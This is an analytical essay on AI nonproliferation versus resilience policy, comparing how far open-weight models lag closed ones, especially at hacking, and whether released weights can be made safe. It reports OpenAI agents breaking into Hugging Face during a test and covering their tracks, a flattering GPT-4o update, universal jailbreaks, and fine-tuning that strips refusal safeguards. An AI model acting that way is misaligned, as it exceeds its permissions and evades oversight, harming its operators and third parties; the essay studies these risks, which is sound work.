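A supporter of restraint could also say that some capabilities favour the attacker so heavily that no realistic buffer is long enough. *How powerful AIs get cheap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the same falling costs as Toner but favours nonproliferation for this reason. It compares AI with cryptography, over which the American government held a near-monopoly for about thirty years. Academics published their own methods in the 1970s, and by the 1990s home computers could run them. The essay argues that this turned out well because encryption mostly protects people, and warns that AI that can design weapons may do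 the opposite. But the history also supports Toner, since the government wanted to keep control and lost it when the technology became cheap.

Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one, and they advise governments to prepare early to restrict such capabilities. Toner can accept restrictions that allow more time to prepare. She can also reply that some defences don't require a model as capable as the attacker's, since a good mask may protect its wearer from a virus that nobody can cure.

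Models that automate AI research are harder to fit into Toner's scheme, because there is no obvious equivalent of a vaccine stockpile against a model that helps build more dangerous ones. If such a model also made training cheaper, it would shorten the buffer for every later capability. Barnett sees this as a reason to prevent such a model from existing, and Toner's own warning about very fast progress does little to answer him.

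Toner and Barnett agree on much of what to do over the next few years. Barnett wants developers to report their models' capabilities to governments, which would also provide the earlier forecasts that Toner wants. Toner thinks monitoring built into chips could help verify agreements between the United States and China, though she doubts it would stop terrorists. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, she finds that many want open releases delayed by a year or two and worry at least as much about AI takeover as about misuse. They still disagree about the end of the buffer. Toner would let the capability spread and rely on the defences people had built by then, while Barnett doubts that governments could contain a catastrophically dangerous model once someone had trained it.

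## The view that resilience matters more than restricting access

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, expect less from delay than Toner does. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that open-weight models trail the best closed ones so closely that restrictions gain a few months at most. They would rather governments made attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, whether or not the attacker used AI.

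### AI as a normal technology

They base this advice on a general view of the technology, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, and then organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around the production line.

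Slow adoption of AI across the economy gives no protection against criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can skip organisational adoption altogether, so they need a separate argument about misuse. That argument depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much help defenders get.

People who hold this view use phishing to explain where defences should go. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the harm comes from how the attacker combines the email with personal data and stolen passwords. Training the model to refuse would deprive honest users of a useful tool, while letting it comply would also help fraudsters. The defences that work are mail filters, browsers that block malicious websites and staff training, which are effective no matter who or what wrote the message.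 Similarly, someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can track dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA without regulating AI companies.

Many defences may be better than one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack has to get past four independent obstacles, each of which stops half of all attempts. One attempt in sixteen succeeds, rising to one in eight if an obstacle disappears. A single restriction on access might also stop fifteen attempts in sixteen at first, but once the weights leak, every attempt succeeds. Kapoor and Narayanan compare such a restriction to a dam, and they expect a breach to do more damage if nobody has invested in other protection.

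The same arithmetic also supports keeping some restrictions. If a restriction on access is added to the other four obstacles and stops half of all attempts, only one attempt in thirty-two succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues want to combine restrictions with hardened infrastructure, so the objection to a single chokepoint applies only to governments that rely on restriction alone. To argue against restrictions as part of such a plan, Kapoor and Narayanan also need to show that restrictions weaken the other defences or have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits.

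### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Much of the 2026 essay is about that cost. It replies to Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which Kapoor and Narayanan read as support for "extraordinary" rules against selling dangerous AI products. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts people because of harms that somebody anticipates, before anyone has demonstrated them. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative exists.
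- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose general-purpose tool somebody else might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification they want for it. They rate voluntary testing before release low on this scale and say it could give defenders time to prepare, a view close to Toner's. They call export controls on chips modest. Licences for every new model and restrictions on open weights would rank much higher.

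In June 2026, a US Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer in the world, according to Nolan in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*. The shutdown of Fable 5 was temporary, as TheZvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2*. The morning after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai, in Beijing, gave subscribers its GLM-5.2 model and promised to publish the weights a week later. The two events had no direct connection, but they show that an order to one country's companies can do little about models made elsewhere.

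Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium was a bottleneck. They see no similar bottleneck for AI, since the core techniques are well known. Like Toner, they expect that governments would have to keep tightening the rules, perhaps restricting open weights first, then paid access to closed models, and then the research that people may publish. The next powerful digital technology would bring the same demands for restriction. They ask supporters of restriction to say where the restrictions would stop.

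The contrast is overstated for training. High-end chips are a physical bottleneck, at least until developers need far fewer of them. Barnett and his co-authors also say in their draft treaty where they would stop, but its limits extend to research, which is what Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

Kapoor and Narayanan refuse to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile by estimating the probability of a catastrophe, though the answer seems to depend on it. They regard published estimates as personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude, and they think a liberal state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

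### Encryption, bomb instructions and bug-finding tools

Proponents of this view cite cases in which a dangerous technology stayed in public hands, such as encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

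In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime by providing instructions.

The third precedent is fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs to find the ones that break it. For years they have found security flaws on a scale that no human can match. Attackers had them too, since anyone could download them, but defenders paid for much of their development and had deeper access to the software being tested, so fuzzers became mainly a tool of defence.

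Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this was painful. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They write that government action might have reduced the harm, and they don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default either. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

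Some of these cases are better guides to AI than others. The history of encryption is better evidence about official overreach than about technologies that kill. Bomb instructions help murderers, but each bomb goes off once, whereas a pathogen spreads by itself. Fuzzers are the closest match, but a fuzzer only finds a flaw, which a skilled person then has to turn into an attack. AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, can do both. By September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan thought it plausible that such agents would upset the balance between attack and defence, and they called for urgent action.

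### Open models as a protection

They also argue that restrictions can make society more fragile. If a few companies supply all the powerful models, thousands of products will share the same weaknesses, just as computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access required for safety work. Restrictions also raise worries about political power. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in an article quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* that it "seems dangerous" to treat "an extreme concentration of power" as the only safe path.

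Supporters of open models gained an example for their case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. Frustration over this led Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations to form an alliance for open security tools. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in *When guardrails go wrong* that the episode showed "why open models actually make cyber defense easier".

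Hugging Face had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. SaferAI had tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology, and it refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

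Delangue and Papadatos have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a model during an attack, but few hospitals do. The episode is also weaker evidence for open weights than Ng suggests, because closed developers could meet the same need by giving vetted defenders quick access to models that do not refuse their requests. Defenders would then need a company's permission, which is a disadvantage in an emergency, but attackers would not be given the same model.

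Commercial interests complicate the argument. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, while developers of closed models would gain from rules restricting the free models they compete with. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate and hidden its difficulties.

### Harms that leave no time to learn

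Internet security improved largely by trial and error. Worms spread, companies found out what had gone wrong, and the next version of the software was safer. This works when people can survive the errors. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone had learned from it, and nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. The Center for AI Safety argues that attackers generally have the advantage, and that even if AI helped scientists develop a vaccine, many people would die waiting for it.

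This objection is strongest against a policy of waiting for harm and then adapting. Kapoor and Narayanan instead want governments to screen DNA orders now, and to ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI so that the experts find the gaps before a terrorist does. Natural epidemics also give health agencies some practice. But no country can practise for every possible pathogen, so resilience against the worst biological attacks would have to work much better the first time than internet security ever did.

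Resilience would also need money and coordination before a disaster, when politicians find both hardest to provide. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in it. In the United States, Congress would have to pass laws and fund them, agencies would have to work together, and someone would have to get warnings to thousands of hospitals and utilities. They suspect that politicians are drawn to restrictions partly because the president can impose them alone. This is a serious weakness in their proposal, which relies on the competent policymaking they say is missing. They answer that restrictions will fail anyway, so governments have to learn to build resilience.

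### Systems that act on their own

The closing-window argument covers both misuse and AI escaping human control, and Kapoor and Narayanan have separate reasons for doubting the second. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable but deny that capability automatically brings power, meaning the ability to change the world. They argue that people have always gained power by using tools, so an advanced AI system should be compared with a person working with AI, not an unaided person.

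They also think that chance limits how well anyone can perform in many fields, and that people are already near that limit. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is easy to check against tournament scores. A tie with the best human teams would be consistent with it, but a clear and lasting lead for AI would refute it.

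On this view, people can control an AI system that isn't perfectly trustworthy without approving its every action. Engineers can give the system only the permissions it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. Companies have a commercial reason to do so, because unreliable systems make bad products. A system that misunderstood instructions in dangerous ways would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. If a system only pretended to behave, developers could examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to catch it.

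"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. It compares this risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Research might likewise show that the risk from misaligned AI is zero. But astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, and AI researchers may not have that long.

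The Hugging Face attack counts against part of this account. OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, before customers and regulators would have made them earn trust. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. They still think known methods of control would have prevented the attack. They also see some support for their view that danger grows gradually, since the agents misbehaved visibly and covered their tracks badly while still far from being able to cause serious harm.

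One visible failure does not show that later ones will be visible too. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, similarly argues that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan allows for this possibility in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

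That exception matters most for open models. Kapoor and Narayanan sort resilience measures into four groups. They expect three of these, which include early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, to help however AI develops. The fourth includes open releases, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue the measures in this group cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course would come too late for models already released. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, whose author generally supports open source, urges people to look for alternatives to regulation while there is still time.

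## How quickly frontier capabilities reach open models

Toner wants society to use the months before a dangerous capability spreads, and Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions delay that spread by only a few months. Both positions depend on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates range from two to ten months, mostly because researchers test different things and use different criteria for when one model has matched another.

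### Computing a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag between closed and open models is to compare dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scores each open model on an index designed to compare models over time. He then counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights were published. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The first closed model to reach that score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 64 days earlier.

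A month later Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and the same calculation gave 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops, so a figure taken on a release day will be lower than the year's average.

By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it was released in July 2024. The lag at release was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026. Open models have become far more capable since 2024, but by this measure they are hardly any closer to the frontier.

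### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale of general capability. In October 2025, it estimated that open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a while in 2024. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind, which gives some idea of how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of index.

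In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since the start of the year. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. Test scores are noisy, so they recalculated the models' index scores many times from random resamples of the results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those resamples, which is a generous rule. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

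The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months is therefore probably at the low end of what the data support. The rise in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the two estimates cover different periods and average the lag in different ways.

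Another comparison from 2026 treated 17 benchmarks separately and set thresholds on each, usually at every five percentage points. It measured the lag as the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months, in line with Raschka's 130 days. Using about 110 such measurements, the comparison estimated the current lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. The lag had grown on both kinds of benchmark since DeepSeek-R1.

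The difference probably arises because developers of open models adjust them to do well on the public tests, or let the questions slip into the training data. Epoch cites such adjustment as a reason its own figure may be too low. Private tests can make open models look worse than they are, because researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run the models through outside hosting companies, which may configure them poorly.

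The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem by downloading Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, and running it on its own servers. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 75% on a public test of software repairs, against 87% for Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 42% against 61%. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

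The mathematics scores in the same assessment were almost useless for measuring a lag, because every model scored about 95% or more. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for all models, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the leading models have all nearly mastered a test, the gap on that test disappears, even if a gap remains on harder work.

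### Hacking

General scores are only a rough guide to danger. Among dangerous capabilities, researchers have measured open models' lag most directly in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such comparison in July 2026, covering GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

It gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest needed only some technical background, while the hardest eight were meant for people with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

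AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, on which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

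AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses these results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month estimate is for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the network suggests it is further behind. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few such networks. The network also had no human defenders or defensive software, so the test provides little evidence of how either model would fare against a well-protected company.

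CAISI used different hacking tests and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. But the best closed models were well ahead by the time GLM-5.2 was released. In one of CAISI's tests, models try to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks and earn points for how far they get. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57%. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in April, two months after the models that GLM-5.2 matched.

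Open models can therefore be a short time behind closed models but much less capable. Researchers measure the lag by how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now, so a sudden advance by closed models shows up only later, if open models take a long time to match it. AISI pointed out in July that it could not predict from its result how long open models would take to match the April advances.

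An early indication came later that month, when British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 on the 32-step network. It reached step 17 on average, according to NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the best American models 28.5. The later steps need more specialist knowledge and longer sequences of actions, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains, so the step counts understate the difference. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI had reported in May that Mythos Preview did so in six of ten and GPT-5.5 in three.

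By October Z.ai had released a stronger model, GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch's hacking index to place it 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can build an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of a flaw. Closed models had just made their big advance at this task. A jc-aiwiki summary of Epoch's work puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. Because the index gives so much weight to exploits, it will show a longer lag than AISI's broader set of tasks, even if both measurements are correct.

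The latest result shows that open models have since matched much of that advance. In December 2026 AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with better protection, including real-time antivirus software. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model from June, five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. On one network Kimi completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither completed the hardest network. With so few attempts, this is no evidence that Kimi is better, but it makes a large difference between the two models unlikely on that network. AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held" since July.

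Raschka's general index puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind the frontier at release, but the model is about five months behind at attacking networks.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
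| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, mostly exploits | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated networks | About 5 |

For hacking, a lag of four to seven months is a reasonable summary of the estimates. None of them separately covers help with biological weapons or the ability to automate AI research, the two capabilities that most worry supporters of restraint, and AISI warns against extending its results to other capabilities. If developers of open models concentrate on coding, as their published scores suggest, their models may be further behind in laboratory biology than in hacking, but that is a guess.

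### A constant lag and the time to prepare

An example with round numbers shows what a steady lag means for defenders. Suppose we measure a model's hacking ability by the longest task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours an expert would need. Closed models start at 8 hours, and this figure doubles every four months. Open models reach each level four months later.

| Month | Closed models | Open models |
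|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 8 | 32 hours | 16 hours |
| 12 | 64 hours | 32 hours |

Open models always have half the ability of closed ones. In general, closed models lead by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

which here is 2^(4 ÷ 4), or 2. A reader of the table might find this reassuring, since open models never catch up. But a hospital has to withstand whatever attackers can download, and that doubles every four months too.

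The hospital gets the same four months to prepare for each new level of capability, and time from one level does not carry over to the next. Closed models can do 16-hour tasks in month 4 and open models can in month 8. For 32-hour tasks, the dates are months 8 and 12. If the hospital starts work on each new defence when a closed model reaches the new level, and the work takes six months, every defence will be two months late.

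A larger lead in ability does not by itself give defenders more time. If ability doubled every two months and the lag stayed at four months, closed models would be four times as capable as open ones. The hospital would still have four months to prepare for each new level, but new levels would arrive twice as often. Defenders gain time only if the lag lengthens or if, as Toner recommends, they start before a closed model has the capability. They can also avoid preparing again for every level by using defences that work against several, such as a backup that no attacker can reach over the network.

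The real figures for hacking are close to those in the example. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, agentlab-fun's summary of a study that used this kind of measure, gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for models since 2024. It also puts GLM-5, an open model from February 2026, 5.7 months behind the frontier, which is again a factor of two.

Even this factor may overstate the protection. The best closed models in the study could complete tasks a little over three hours long half the time. When the researchers let one of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, use 10 million tokens on the tasks it had failed, that length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up for the factor of two by using more of them.

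### Unreleased models

The measured lag is shorter than the time between a capability first existing and anyone being able to download it, because every estimate counts from when the public, or at least outside testers, can use a closed model. The developer has the model before then, and may never release it. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons.

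Defenders benefit from this extra time only if the developer tells them about the model or lets them use it. The same fact is bad news on Barnett's view, because he considers the training of a dangerous model the decisive moment, and outsiders may not learn of it until months later.

### From a server to a home computer

A published model may still be too large for most people to run. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, already had about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, around thirty times the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card. Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, and DeepSeek V4 Pro both need a server, which a private user has to buy or rent.

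Paying a hosting company by the token costs much less. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in the December tests cost about $42. These sums would not deter a criminal gang. A hosting company can watch for abuse and close accounts, so the size of the largest models leaves one point of control, but only over people who cannot get their own server.

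That control disappears when an equally capable model fits on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Its *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's findings through late October 2026, contains no later measurement of this lag.

Epoch AI's index allows a rough check, however. In February 2026 Alibaba offered a hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the model would fit on a high-end gaming card. It scores 144.9 on the scale Epoch published in May, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), which Anthropic had released a year and a day earlier, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), from April 2025. The small model's score is uncertain by several points, but a lag of about a year still looks right.

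Defenders have less time to prepare for organised groups than for individuals. A group that can rent a server gets a capability perhaps four to seven months after the first closed model has it. Someone working alone on a gaming computer, with no company watching, gets it after about a year. Hacking capabilities may take longer to reach gaming computers, because small models may do worse on private tests and long attacks than their scores on a general index suggest.

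### Why open models catch up

The falling cost that Pilz and colleagues describe partly explains how open models catch up. Developers can also improve a model they already have. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, from two months earlier, and all its gains come from post-training, the training that follows the first and largest stage. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploitation. Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it expanded this training.

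eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This needs no access to anybody else's model, only tasks that a computer can mark.

The most disputed cause is distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions and tasks to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives it the results of methods that may have taken another company years and a great deal of computation to develop.

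Outsiders have accused both leading Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, of distilling American models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

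Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters also quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several.

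If distillation is the main reason the lag is short, American companies could lengthen it by catching the accounts that collect answers in bulk, or by letting fewer people use their best models. These nonproliferation measures would achieve little if cheaper training and the Chinese companies' own research matter more. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking. That is some evidence for distillation, because one would expect the same results if Moonshot had trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks a few months later, so any shortage of hacking answers did not hold Moonshot back for long. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress came from other companies' models.

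### When developers choose to wait

The lag also depends on when a developer decides to publish. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, while the company tested and strengthened its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation and that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model.

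This is a very short version of the delay that Toner recommends. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lag and a fifteenth of a seven-month one. It gave the security partners an early look, but it would have done little for a hospital that needs six months to replace its old software. GLM-5.3 was also the leading open model for hacking at the time, so nobody else could have undone the delay by publishing an equivalent. Waiting achieves much less when a company's rivals are about to release something just as good.

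## Whether released or stolen models can be made safe or recalled

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, during which it could still change the model, choose who used it or cancel the release. It lost all three options when it published the weights, so developers who publish weights have to build any lasting safety into them before release.

### What a developer gives up

Most of the protection around a closed model is outside its weights. It comes from monitoring, bans and separate programs, called classifiers, that look for dangerous requests and answers. As AISI points out, these safeguards require control over access, so a developer permanently loses them by publishing the weights. The developer can publish a classifier with the model, which may prevent accidents or deter unskilled users, but anyone who runs the model privately can switch the classifier off.

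A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to correct its mistakes. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

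Fine-tuning can remove a published model's refusal training, and users sometimes weaken it by accident when they adapt a model to their own work. Few people can modify the largest models, because doing so takes expertise and expensive equipment. But one group that succeeds can publish the altered copy for everyone else, and Casper's team found thousands of open models modified specifically to disable safeguards.

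### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learns dangerous information, nobody can extract that information from it later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several versions of a small language model, with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. The strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage of training, and it let nearly half back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

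The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not suffer.

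Next they tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. After 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), the models still resisted relearning it. Earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps.

This is the best result so far for a lasting safeguard, but the attack was modest. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour, and used less than 0.06% as much text as the original training. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Filtering therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. The main difficulty may be finding the right text, though nobody has established how hard that would be for a terrorist group.

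Filtering also fails when somebody gives the model the missing information. The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, as a web search might. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model's help, but a capable model might still help a novice understand and combine several papers. Adding a technique that disrupts the model's processing of a forbidden subject stopped it from using the passage, but no defence the researchers tried withstood extra training combined with supplied text.

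Filtering training data seems to work when developers remove a whole scientific field, but less well when they target narrow topics or general tendencies such as being abusive. It may not help much with hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a security flaw as to exploit it. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, according to Casper's team, and developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why.

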